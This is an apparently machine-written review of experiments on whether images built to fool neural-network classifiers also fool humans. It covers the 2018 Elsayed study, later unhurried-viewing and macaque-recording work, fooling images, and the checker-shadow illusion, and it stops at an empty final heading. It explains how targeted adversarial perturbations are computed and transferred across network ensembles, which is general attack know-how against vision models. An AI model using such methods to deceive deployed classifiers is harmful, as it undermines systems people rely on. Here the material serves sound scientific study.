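# Do humans have adversarial examples? The 2018 Elsayed experiment and the debate over human and machine perception

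## The 2018 experiment: can pictures built to fool networks fool people?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model give a wrong answer. In the standard illustration, an image classifier, which is a neural network that assigns labels to pictures, correctly labels a photograph of a panda. Someone then adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, across the whole picture. The classifier changes its answer to "gibbon", while a person sees the same panda in both versions. The perturbation looks like static, but an algorithm creates it by working out, for every pixel, which direction of change makes the wrong label more probable.

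Researchers keep the perturbation small by limiting its size, written ε. Pixel values in an ordinary digital picture run from 0 to 255 in steps of one. The most common limit, the L∞ norm, caps how much any single pixel may change. An alternative, the L2 norm, caps the total length of the change over all pixels taken together. In the panda picture no pixel changes by even one full step, so an ordinary image file could not store the difference. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, note that an attack can work with a limit of two steps. Training a classifier on perturbed pictures makes its answers more stable, but only up to a point. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list four strong classifiers trained this way. Their accuracy still drops from 71–80% on clean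 photographs to 42–62% when an attacker may change each pixel by four steps.

Before 2018, the common view was that adversarial perturbations do not affect human vision, but nobody had tested this thoroughly until Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues did so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018). The team, mostly from the research group Google Brain, built pictures to fool networks and showed them to 38 people, each picture for about a sixteenth of a second. The pictures shifted people's answers in the same direction as the networks'.

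They thought either result would be useful. If the brain resists these attacks, resistance is possible and engineers can look for the mechanism. If it doesn't, engineers should perhaps worry less about building a network that nothing can fool and more about keeping systems secure despite fallible parts.

To build a perturbation, the algorithm needs the gradient, which is how much the probability of the wrong label rises or falls for a tiny change in each pixel. Anyone with a network's internal weights can compute the gradient, but nobody can compute it for a brain. The experiment therefore relied on transfer, the success of a perturbation against a system whose inner workings the attacker never used. Perturbations often transfer between networks with different designs or training data, and earlier work had found that a picture built to fool five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth.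 Elsayed and colleagues built pictures to fool ten networks and tested whether they also fooled people.

Elsayed and colleagues had some reason to think this might work. Perturbations that have to fool many networks, or work from many viewing angles, sometimes start to resemble a recognizable object. An earlier team designed a printed patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" whatever else is in view, and the patch has visibly toaster-like features. In the Elsayed team's own trials, a cat picture looked more dog-like to people as the number of networks attacked increased.

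### What counts as a mistake

Whether people have adversarial examples depends partly on the definition, and two common misreadings would settle the matter in advance.

Elsayed and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, a definition that one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had given with other colleagues in 2017. A mistake is a departure from the right answer, whoever makes it. Their example is the task of judging whether a number is prime, which has a correct answer that people in a hurry are probably bad at finding, and nobody would want a model to copy them. On the first misreading, an adversarial example is instead a picture that a network labels differently from a person. No person could be fooled by one, because human judgement cannot differ from itself.

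An adversarial change doesn't have to be invisible either. Reading the term that way would also rule people out by definition, because a perturbation that changes what someone reports has changed what they perceive. In some domains, such as text, invisible changes aren't even possible, since anyone can see a single altered letter.

The right answer is harder to define for pictures than for prime numbers, because a perturbed photograph is no longer a photograph of any real scene. As a working rule, the team treated the label people gave to the clean picture as correct and assumed that the perturbations were too small to change it.

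### Building the pictures

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Many of the categories are too specific for ordinary viewers ("Chesapeake Bay retriever"), so the team merged some of them into six familiar classes in three pairs: dog and cat (the "pets" group), spider and snake ("hazard"), and broccoli and cabbage ("vegetables"). A network's probability for "dog" was the sum of its probabilities for all the breeds.

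All ten networks were convolutional, the usual type at the time, which passes a picture through a stack of learned filters. In front of each network, the team placed a layer that imitates the eye by keeping the middle of the picture sharp and blurring it more towards the edges. They set the amount of blur from measurements of the macaque visual system and the distance between viewer and screen. Without the blur, the algorithm could have put much of the perturbation into fine detail near the edges, where a person staring at the centre would not see it. The blur may have made little difference, however. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), an overlapping team, did not detect a reliable gain from it in the later experiments they reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

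The attack was targeted, meaning that it aimed at one particular wrong answer. For a clean picture X and a target class such as "dog", the algorithm looks for the perturbed picture X′ that solves

minimise −log P(target | X′), subject to ‖X′ − X‖∞ ≤ ε

The first part rewards a high probability for the target. The second is the L∞ limit. P is the geometric mean of the ten networks' probabilities, which is low if any one of them is near zero, so a perturbation scores badly if it raises the target's probability in nine networks but leaves it near zero in the tenth. In each round of the search, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts every pixel value by 2 in whichever direction helps, and clips any value that is now more than ε from its original. With ε at 32, a pixel needs at least sixteen rounds to reach the limit.

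For the main condition the team then kept only those pictures that fooled all ten networks.

### Four conditions and what each rules out

Each of the 38 people sat 61 cm from a screen with a high refresh rate and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns for 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut off further processing of the picture. The viewer then had a little over two seconds to make a forced choice between two buttons, for instance "cat" or "dog", with no button for "neither" or "not sure". Each person completed between 140 and 950 trials.

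The experiment limited people's time with each picture for two reasons. Given longer, people label such pictures almost perfectly, which would leave too few errors to reveal a small effect. The team also wanted human vision to work more like the ten networks, which do only a forward pass. In the visual cortex, signals also travel backwards from later stages to earlier ones, but a picture shown briefly and then masked leaves time for little more than a single forward pass.

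The team used clean pictures to measure baseline accuracy, which was already short of perfect at this speed. They compared it with accuracy on the same kind of pictures after adding a perturbation that pushed each one towards the other class in its pair, for example a cat towards "dog". The perturbation had a size of ε = 32, an eighth of the brightness scale. People could see that something was off, but the team chose a perturbation that large to improve the odds of an effect.

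But any noise of that strength might make people err more. So in a third condition, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version has the same strength and nearly the same statistics as the original, and differs mainly because it no longer lines up with the picture. If people make more errors with the unflipped perturbation, noise alone can't explain the difference.

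A perturbation that lines up with a cat might still simply hide the cat, without suggesting a dog. The fourth condition, which the paper labels "false", addresses this. The team took a picture from an unrelated class, such as an airplane, perturbed it towards "dog" or "cat" with a slightly larger ε of 40, and asked viewers whether it was a cat or a dog. Both answers are wrong, and hiding the airplane gives no reason to prefer either, so viewers should choose the targeted class half the time if the perturbation carries no information for them. A viewer who likes cats and always presses "cat" would also match the targeted class half the time, because equal numbers of pictures are perturbed towards each animal.

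As a smaller precaution, the team removed pet photographs with big green lawns. Nearly all of them were of dogs, so a viewer could have scored well by answering "dog" to anything green.

### What happened

Elsayed and colleagues first tested the pictures on two networks outside the group of ten, a standard one (ResNet V2 50) and an adversarially trained one (Inception V3). The pictures fooled these networks between 57% and 89% of the time, and adversarial training gave no protection at this perturbation size. According to the final text, the flipped perturbations affected under 1.5% of the two networks' answers. Going by the supplementary tables, that figure counts only answers that moved to the targeted class. Accuracy fell by more, in the worst case from 96% to 85%. So the flipped perturbations mildly reduce accuracy, as ordinary noise would, but they rarely move answers to the targeted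 class.

In the "false" condition, viewers chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time in all three image groups, as expected from the attack. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes, followed by pets and then vegetables. In a later talk, *Adversarial examples for humans*, Elsayed (2021) described the bias towards the target as stronger in quick answers than in slow ones. Slides by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), with nearly the same title as the final paper, break the answers down by reaction time. The effect misses statistical significance in several of the time ranges, so it was not uniform across answers. The team interpreted the quick answers as a sign that people were confident when the perturbation worked.

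When the right answer was on offer, people made more errors on perturbed pictures than on clean ones, and more than on flipped ones. The second comparison is the one that counts. Pooled over all trials it was highly significant for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and borderline for the hazard group (p = 0.05). The 2018 paper plots these human accuracies without printing the numbers, but its supplement allows a count of how many people did worse:

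| Group | People tested | Worse than on clean pictures | Worse than on flipped perturbations | Standard test network fooled | Adversarially trained test network fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87% | 89% |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85% | 87% |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57% | 74% |

The rows add up to 91 rather than 38 because some people took part in more than one group. The attack lowered accuracy relative to the flipped control in 61 of those 91 cases.

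In this part of the experiment, by contrast, people responded more slowly to perturbed pictures, though only two of the comparisons reached significance. The team guessed that features of the true class were competing with features of the target class, which cannot happen in the "false" condition because the true class isn't among the answers.

The 2023 follow-up gives the size of the effect, which the 2018 paper does not. In its Experiment 1, errors rose over the flipped control by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval). This is the 2018 experiment reported again, not a replication. It has 38 participants, with 35, 24 and 32 in the same three class pairs, and uses the same screen and exposure times. Veerabadran and colleagues also say in their data statement that the experiment first appeared in the 2018 paper.

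The 4-to-9-point effect in people is small compared with the effect on the two test networks, which lost 72 to 89 points of accuracy when the perturbation went from flipped to upright. The comparison is rough because only the networks could give answers outside the pair, but no adjustment for that would close the gap. The team concludes in its slides that people are much more robust than the models, even when hurried.

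### How far the result reaches

In a published review of *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), a referee for the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) suspected that the effect might come from cats and dogs looking alike when people see them for an instant. The controls are a fairly good answer to this. Cats look just as much like dogs when the perturbation is flipped, so resemblance alone should cause as many errors there, and the "false" pictures showed neither animal before they were perturbed.

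A more serious worry is that the perturbation hides parts of the image. An upright perturbation can sit exactly on the edges that distinguish a cat from a dog, while a flipped one mostly misses them. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 new people the cat and dog task with no time limit, and they still made more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). Haste cannot explain that difference, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that some of the 2018 effect of 4 to 9 points may come from hidden detail rather than from people picking up dog-like features in a cat. The "false" condition is better evidence that people pick up such features, because hiding parts of an airplane does not make it look more like a dog than a cat, but the 2018 paper shows the size of that bias only in a plot.

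The time limit also seems to matter. The paper's main example is a picture of a spider that the team perturbed towards "snake". Four of the six people who saw it briefly called it a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the clean version. After the experiment, the team emailed the perturbed picture to 13 participants, who could look at it for as long as they liked, and none of them called it a snake. These samples are tiny, but the slides also report, as a general result, that the transfer to people "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. In his talk, Elsayed named this as one of two main limitations. The other was that the perturbation was at least four times as large as is usually needed to fool networks. Later experiments with unlimited viewing and smaller perturbations did find a slight bias, but they used a different task.

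The early version of the paper opens with an unusual case, an altered picture of a cat that looks like a dog even to people who take their time. The white whiskers and the outline of the cat's head against the wall are still there, but most viewers would need to have them pointed out. The working rule for mistakes is hard to apply here, because it is unclear whether the picture fools people or the algorithm has turned it into a picture of a dog. In the final version, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues argue that they did fool their viewers, because people without a time limit still gave most of the pictures their original label. They are using the unhurried viewers' answers to judge the hurried viewers' answers. This is reasonable for their experiment, but it wouldn't work for a perturbation that also changed what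 unhurried viewers saw, because nobody would be left to say what the picture was of. The final version acknowledges that fooling people without a time limit will require a better standard of truth than human labelling.

By then the title had also changed from fooling "Human and Computer Vision" to fooling "Time-Limited Humans", a narrower description that fits the data better. The abstract no longer contained the phrase "the first adversarial examples designed to fool humans".

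Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why a longer look protects people. The one they call likely is that, with more time, feedback from later stages of vision and deliberate thought correct the first impression. If so, networks with feedback connections should be harder to fool. The other is that the attack may not transfer to unhurried people because the ten forward-only networks are a poor model of a brain that has had time to use its feedback. In that case, an attacker with a more brain-like network might be able to make pictures that fool people however long they look. Both explanations could be partly true. The 2018 data cannot separate them because none of the ten networks had any feedback.

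## The case that human vision can be attacked too

The 2018 pictures did not fool people who took their time. If that was only because the ten networks were a poor guide to the brain, a better attack should fool these people too. Attackers can only use perturbations designed for networks, so people may look robust partly because nobody can attack their vision directly. Reznik and colleagues mention Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that each biological visual system may have its own weak points, which stay hidden because experimenters cannot target one person's vision.

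According to Veerabadran and colleagues, Ford and others argued on theoretical grounds in 2019 that any classifier with many inputs, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some errors on noisy or naturally varying pictures. People make such errors. But the argument doesn't imply that the same pictures fool both people and networks, and only experiments can show whether they do.

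### Pairs of pictures and no time limit

In Experiments 2 to 5, Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and reduced the perturbation from 32 steps to between 2 and 16. They showed two altered versions of one photograph side by side, left them on the screen until the viewer chose, and asked a question such as which one looked more cat-like. Because both versions show the same thing, viewers cannot choose based on the photograph's obvious content, so even a weak influence from the perturbation could affect the choice. Between 389 and 396 people took part online in each experiment.

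Experiments 2 to 4 differ in what the two versions are:

- **Experiment 2** used, for example, a photograph of a cat. One version raised the networks' probability for "cat" and the other lowered it. The question is a natural one, but a perturbation could make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture.
- **Experiment 3** used a photograph of something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation mirrored left to right. The two perturbations are equally strong, but the unmirrored one distorts the picture more to the eye. A further control indicated that viewers were not simply picking the more distorted picture.
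- **Experiment 4** pushed one version towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". In alternating blocks, the team asked which was more cat-like and which was more truck-like. Someone who always prefers the sharper or stranger picture would choose the same one both times and score 50%. The drawback is that the question is odd, since viewers may have to decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat.

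In all three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in Experiment 2 and 5 to 7 points in the other two (95% intervals). The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was already reliable at two steps. At that size, people's choices followed the perturbation on 52% of trials in Experiment 4, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to build the perturbations. Inattentive viewers pull the human figure towards 50%, but the team considers this a minor factor.

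These experiments also help address the concern about hidden detail, which the team's unhurried cat-or-dog test had not resolved. In Experiment 4, hiding part of an omelette image would not give people a reason to judge it more like a cat in one block and more like a truck in the next.

Experiment 5 compared convolutional guide networks with self-attention ones, which can directly relate distant patches of a picture. With perturbations of 16 steps, people chose the self-attention version as the better likeness of the target more often, by 10 to 13 points. Its perturbations tended to follow the edges in the photograph. Self-attention networks are wired less like the visual cortex than convolutional ones, so Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks mainly share a sensitivity to subtle statistical patterns in natural pictures, rather than an architecture. The result also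 means that an attack's effect on people depends on which network the attacker starts from.

However, these results don't show people making mistakes, because it isn't an error to find one omelette slightly more cat-like than another. When the team showed single pictures and asked what was in them, people made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. People with unlimited time do pick up information from the perturbation, but at these sizes it rarely makes them misidentify what is in the photograph.

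### Attacking neurons in a monkey

Another approach is to attack the visual system before it produces an answer. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in one macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects. They compare this area loosely to the layer just before a network's final decision.

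They had no weights for the monkey's brain, so they built a substitute from an adversarially trained network, adding an output layer that predicted the response at each site. They used it to compute perturbations, then showed the monkey clean and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each and counted the electrical spikes at each site. They retrained the substitute on the results and repeated the process over six days. Between the second day and the sixth, the effect of the smallest perturbations on the neurons grew by a factor of 2.7.

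For a site with response r, the team defined sensitivity at perturbation size ε as

s(ε) = average over pictures x of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ]

where δ is the perturbation. They divided this by the standard deviation of the site's responses to clean pictures, which puts brain sites and network units on a common scale. By this measure the monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in a standard network. They were slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks.

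The monkey's measured sensitivity is a lower bound because sensitivity is defined as the largest change that any perturbation of a given size could cause. For the network units, the team could search with full knowledge of the weights, and they kept the best of 100 attempts. For the monkey, they had only perturbations generated with an imperfect substitute model, so they may have missed more damaging ones. A better attack could therefore only make the monkey's neurons look more vulnerable relative to the adversarially trained networks.

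The perturbations were also small. When 50 people tried to tell perturbed pictures from clean ones at an L2 size of 1, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, they were right 51% of the time, close to chance. At a size of about 4, a perturbed picture from a category that normally draws a weak response from a site could draw as strong a response as the site's most effective category. At 10, the average response was 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for the most effective categories. Yet these pictures usually didn't look to people like members of those categories.

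Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, because perception seems stable while the responses of the neurons behind it are easy to change. Either recognition is less robust than people assume, or the brain corrects the errors by pooling signals from many neurons or at a later stage of processing. Only the first explanation would support the case for human vulnerability, and recordings from single sites are not enough to determine which is right.

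A follow-up by Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, reported six experiments on three monkeys, with about ten sites in each. Nearly imperceptible changes pushed activity in a pattern the team had chosen, typically by 2.7 standard deviations, with smaller side effects. The team did not test what the monkeys perceived, and suggested that many different states of this brain area may correspond to much the same percept.

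### Robust networks as guides

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) reported the largest effects on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They recruited 119 people online and showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no mask. Viewers then chose among nine animal categories, such as dog, frog and crab, with no time limit. The team generated the perturbations using four versions of the ResNet50 network, one standard and three that they had adversarially trained to different degrees.

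Perturbations made with the standard network barely changed people's answers. With an adversarially trained network and an L2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations targeted a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. As a baseline, blending in photographs from the target category up to the same L2 limit had no effect. People were still harder to disrupt than a comparable robust network, for which perturbations about half as large had the same effect, but the gap was much narrower than in the 2018 experiment.

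Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds. The 2018 team had suggested that a more brain-like network, one with feedback connections, might fool people however long they looked. In this experiment, adversarial training made the difference. No version of ResNet50 has feedback, so an attack doesn't need a feedback network to work on people who look for most of a second.

Work on brain responses also suggests that a standard network's failure to fool people is weak evidence that people can't be fooled. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) examines networks that predict neural activity. It finds that perturbations made with robust networks transfer between designs and change the picture in meaningful ways, while those made with standard networks don't transfer. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes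 of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, by Jagadeesh, Fel and colleagues, compares a standard and a robust ResNet50. The two predicted macaque neurons' responses to natural pictures almost equally well, but differed dramatically in how well they could control those neurons.

### How small is a small perturbation?

The teams all describe their perturbations as small, but they use different limits. The pictures in the nine-category experiment have 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values. Spread evenly over all of them, an L2 size of 30 comes to

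30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077 of the full range, or about 20 grey levels out of 255.

This is the root-mean-square change, which allows a rough comparison. An L∞ limit restricts the largest change, so it also caps this average, which can't exceed the largest change.

| Source | Result | Limit | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | People cannot tell perturbed from clean | L2 of 1 | 0.7 |
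| Veerabadran and colleagues | 52% of choices follow the perturbation (Experiment 4) | L∞ of 2 | at most 2 |
| Guo and colleagues | A monkey's site responds as if to its favourite category | L2 of about 4 | about 2.6 |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | People still label most single pictures correctly | L∞ of 16 | at most 16 |
| Gaziv and colleagues | About 90% of people's answers change | L2 of 30 | about 20 |
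| Elsayed and colleagues | Hurried people make 4 to 9 points more errors | L∞ of 32 | at most 32 |

Perturbation size alone doesn't explain the results. The 2018 perturbations were probably larger than those in the nine-category experiment and had a far weaker effect, though the tasks were different. But the 90% figure comes from perturbations about ten times as large as the two-step ones that first made adversarial examples famous.

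The L2 limit is also looser because it lets an algorithm concentrate its changes in one place. If the algorithm alters only a tenth of the values, it can move each of them by about 62 grey levels, which is enough to draw something. An L∞ limit of 16 prevents this because no value can move by more than 16 levels.

Guo and colleagues had made a similar complaint about the 2018 experiment, whose perturbation they convert to an L2 size of 48.7. They wrote that fooling people is trivial above about 20, because anyone can paste in a target object without using a model. Two of them, Lee and DiCarlo, then co-wrote the 2023 paper that uses perturbations of up to 30. That paper defends its limit on the grounds that random noise of this size doesn't change people's answers, and that two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Its blending baseline also shows that not every perturbation within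 the limit works. However, blending spreads a faint second photograph over the whole picture, which is a much less efficient way to show people a target object, such as a frog, than drawing it.

### Were people fooled, or did the picture change?

The main objection is that if an algorithm draws a frog on a picture of a dog and people say "frog", they may just be describing what is there.

The nine-category experiment makes the objection hard to dismiss. When the team started from pictures of uniform random noise, people chose the target category 70% of the time. The noise had no true category, so people weren't mistaking one category for another. The algorithm had made something that looked enough like the target for people to choose it. When it starts from a photograph of a dog, it may likewise be adding something that looks like the target.

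Two pictures can differ only slightly and still belong to different classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made small perturbations that changed a picture's class according to human labellers but left a robust network's answer the same. In these cases the network is wrong, because its answer should have changed too.

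The problem already affects how researchers score networks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked a highly robust network on a standard test of 10,000 tiny pictures, with an L∞ limit of 8. The network got 2,629 of them wrong. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled those pictures, and the team classed 727 as "invalid", meaning they no longer fitted their original labels. The team estimates that people would score only about 90% on the whole test, though three raters from the team are weak evidence for that estimate. The paper also describes such pictures inconsistently, in one place as showing "brittleness in human visual perception" and in another as faulty test items. These descriptions conflict because, if a picture no longer fits the label "horse", a person who doesn't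 say "horse" has made no error.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a similar case under the same limit, in which most of an audience took a perturbed picture of a house for a road. According to the note, this challenges the usual assumption that perturbations of this size never change what a picture shows.

The 2018 team answered the objection by treating unhurried viewers' labels as correct. If most people called a dog picture a frog even when they could look for as long as they liked, "frog" would be the right answer by that test, and the 90% disruption would contain hardly any mistakes. The correct label can't stay "dog" just because the file began as a photograph of a dog, since then even replacing every pixel with a photograph of a frog would leave "dog" as the correct label. The right answer changes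 somewhere between a two-step change and a complete replacement, and people's labels can't be used to find that point if the question is whether people are mistaken.

The objection applies to some of the evidence more than the rest. In the paired-picture experiments, the photographs clearly hadn't changed category, but there was no wrong answer. In the monkey recordings, the changes could be too small for people to notice, but the monkey only had to watch the screen, not report what it saw. The nine-category experiment got people to abandon the original answer, but the changes were large enough to put that answer in doubt. The unhurried cat-or-dog test comes closest to avoiding these problems, because most people still saw the right animal and a few more made a real error. However, the effect was under five points, and hidden detail could account for it.

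A better test would need a right answer that doesn't depend on how the picture looks to anyone. One way is to ask about something measurable in the altered picture, such as which of two patches is brighter or how many dots there are. A computer can check the answer after the perturbation, so it is clear when a person gets it wrong. Another way is to alter a real object instead of an image file. If someone paints a pattern on a turtle's shell, people who take the animal for a crab are mistaken because it is still a turtle.

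## The case that human errors differ in kind, and the comparison with optical illusions

The case that human errors differ in kind rests largely on images that don't depict anything, whereas experiments that try to fool people usually start from a photograph of something. In 2015 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune produced "fooling images", patterns that a network labels as familiar objects with near certainty. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random variations and keeps the ones that raise the network's confidence. One image shows segmented black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, and the network AlexNet labels it "crossword puzzle". Nguyen and colleagues called such pictures "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". If that is right, networks make a kind of mistake that people never make.

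### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this on people, which Nguyen's team had not done. They told participants that a machine had labelled each picture, sometimes surprisingly, and asked them to guess the label. Given the network's label and a random one from another picture, participants picked the network's label 74% of the time. When they chose from the labels of all 48 pictures, 88% of participants beat chance. The figure was 90% when the instructions didn't mention the machine and just asked "What is this?"

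The 88% is a share of people, not of answers, and Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, thought readers would confuse the two. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures should match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out what that rule would give for blindfolded participants. The chance of k matches is

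P(k) = C(48, k) × (1/48)^k × (47/48)^(48−k)

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 48. About 26% of blindfolded people would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one, so the score would be 26 + 37/2, or about 45%.

They preferred to measure the average share of pictures on which a person agreed with the network. In the 48-label task this was about 10%, or fewer than five of the 48 pictures, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 participants in the two versions of the task agreed with the network on even half the pictures.

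Firestone was one of the reviewers of the critical paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* The journal published the review, most of which comes from a reviewer who writes as an author of the 2019 study. He compares the dispute to testing a diet that someone has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, that claim is false, even if most of them lose only a pound. In the same way, he argues, counting the people who beat chance is a suitable test of "totally unrecognizable". He also reports that Nguyen had since agreed that the phrase might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that the two measures answer different questions, and they removed the words "statistically unsound". But they also pointed out that the 2019 paper had claimed more than this, including "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine.

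Both sides are right about the question they address. People agreed with the network at five times the chance rate, so the pictures were not "totally unrecognizable", but people still disagreed with it on nine pictures out of ten.

### Why people agree at all

Both sides also think that people make educated guesses. A golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel, so anyone who has to choose between those two will pick the bagel, as the network did. The two sides disagree about whether human and machine perception are alike beyond such guesses.

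Dujmović and colleagues replaced the random wrong answers with labels that also fit the picture. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. They offered people "volcano" alongside "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all involve a glowing orange curve. Over ten pictures, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time with such competing labels, where chance is 25%, and 49.8% of the time with random ones. Zhou and Firestone had run a similar test with the network's first and second choices ("bagel" or "pretzel"), and people still leaned towards the first. But when a network gives its first choice 99% confidence, it barely distinguishes among the rest, so its second choice may not be the alternative that tempts people most.

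In the review, Firestone objects that the researchers picked the competing labels by eye, so it is no surprise that the labels appealed to other people too. This is fair, and it means that 28.5% is not a typical rate of agreement. But it doesn't explain why the network gave almost no weight to "table lamp", which was among its 1,000 labels.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) bases the general argument for his side on the distinction between performance, which is what a system does, and competence, which is what it knows. A baby who drops a toy may know that things fall but have poor motor control. A network has to answer with one of its labels, so it can't report that something looks like a crossword puzzle but isn't one. People under the same restriction start to agree with the network. Firestone interprets the network's confidence as confidence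 that "crossword puzzle" is the best label available, not that the picture shows a crossword puzzle. This explains well why a network gives a meaningless pattern any label at all, but it is less helpful in explaining why the network is nearly certain of "volcano" when people with the same options are almost evenly split.

Other results count against the idea that people and networks share a sense of what each category looks like. Dujmović and colleagues had one group of people choose the most and least convincing of five fooling images for each category, then tested a second group on both sets. The network was equally confident about both, but people agreed with it well above chance on the most convincing images and below chance on the least convincing. The team also made pictures resembling television static and asked people which of three contained, say, a robin. People did no better than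 chance, and no single picture reliably beat it. Firestone accepts that result but suspects that human eyes are too coarse to pick up the pattern, in which case the failure would come from people's eyesight rather than their concept of a robin. That may be true of static, but Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

Zhou and Firestone had also conjectured that attacks that use visible noise and work on many systems will tend to produce pictures that people think resemble the target. Dujmović and colleagues' last experiment comes close to a direct test, using 20 fooling images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the other labels were random, but slightly below chance when the other labels fitted the picture. The conjecture therefore holds in a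 weak form, because the pictures look somewhat like their targets but at least as much like other things.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, turns the usual attack around. Instead of a small change that alters the network's answer, he looks for a large one that leaves it alone:

D(x, x′) > ε and f(x′) = y

Here x is the original picture, x′ the altered one, D the distance between them, f(x′) the network's answer and y the correct label. On tiny colour photographs, Borji used changes with an L2 size of about 16, or some 74 grey levels per value if spread evenly. The objects dissolve into coloured noise, but the network keeps its original label with almost full confidence. A second network, which he did not use to make the pictures, still got 49% right, but on larger photographs it kept the label only about 10% of the time. Networks therefore differ from one another in this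 respect, as well as from people, and another network may also fail to recognise a picture that people cannot. Borji tested only five people, so the evidence on the human side of the comparison is thin.

### Inside the brain and the network

The disagreement between people and neural networks could arise early, in how they process a picture, or only at the final answer. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) investigated where it arises in *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, using brain scans of three people, one of them an author. They used 40 photographs and two adversarial versions of each. One was a slightly perturbed copy, which people recognize and AlexNet mislabels. The other looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence.

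For each set of 40 pictures, the team tabulated how differently a brain area responded to the two pictures in each pair. They then measured how closely each adversarial set's table matched the one for the photographs. In all five visual areas they examined, the perturbed copies matched the photographs far better than the noise did, in line with what people see.

AlexNet's answers go the other way, but its internal activity does so only in the eighth and last layer, which gives the answer. In each of the first seven layers, the perturbed copies matched the photographs at least as well as the noise did. Zhang and colleagues take this mismatch between activity and answers as a drastic difference from the brain, where activity and perception agree. The result also supports a milder reading, that the network groups the pictures much as the brain does until its last step. The brain result is weaker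 evidence than it looks, because early visual areas respond mostly to what is physically in a picture and would separate noise from photographs however the viewer perceived them.

### What an optical illusion gets wrong

People make visual errors that they cannot correct. One of the clearest examples is the checker-shadow illusion, which the vision scientist Edward Adelson published in 1995. A cylinder stands on a checkerboard and casts a shadow across it. Square A is a dark square in full light, and square B is a pale square in the shadow. The two are the same grey on the page, but B looks much lighter.

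The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the light falling on it multiplied by the share that it reflects. Suppose that the dark squares reflect 30% and the pale ones 60%, and that the shadow halves the light from 100 units to 50. Then A sends 100 × 0.3 = 30 units to the eye, and B sends 50 × 0.6 = 30. The eye receives only the product, and the brain has to work out the two factors. A common account in vision science, which goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century, is that it settles on the most probable scene. In modern notation,

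P(scene | image) ∝ P(image | scene) × P(scene)

The first factor on the right is how well a scene would explain the image, and the second is how common such scenes are. Regular checkerboards and soft-edged shadows are common, so a pale square in shadow is the best explanation. This inference is right about the paint on the pictured board, which is usually what matters to someone looking at a real board, but it also produces the illusion by making viewers misjudge the light coming from the square.

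Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to explain why people don't mistake noise for objects. They suggest that a classifier learns only which label best fits a picture, whereas people also weigh how likely an object is to produce that picture. A robin, for example, almost never looks like static, so people don't see static as a robin. If they are right, the habit that causes the checker-shadow illusion also protects people from fooling images.

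### Are illusions adversarial examples?

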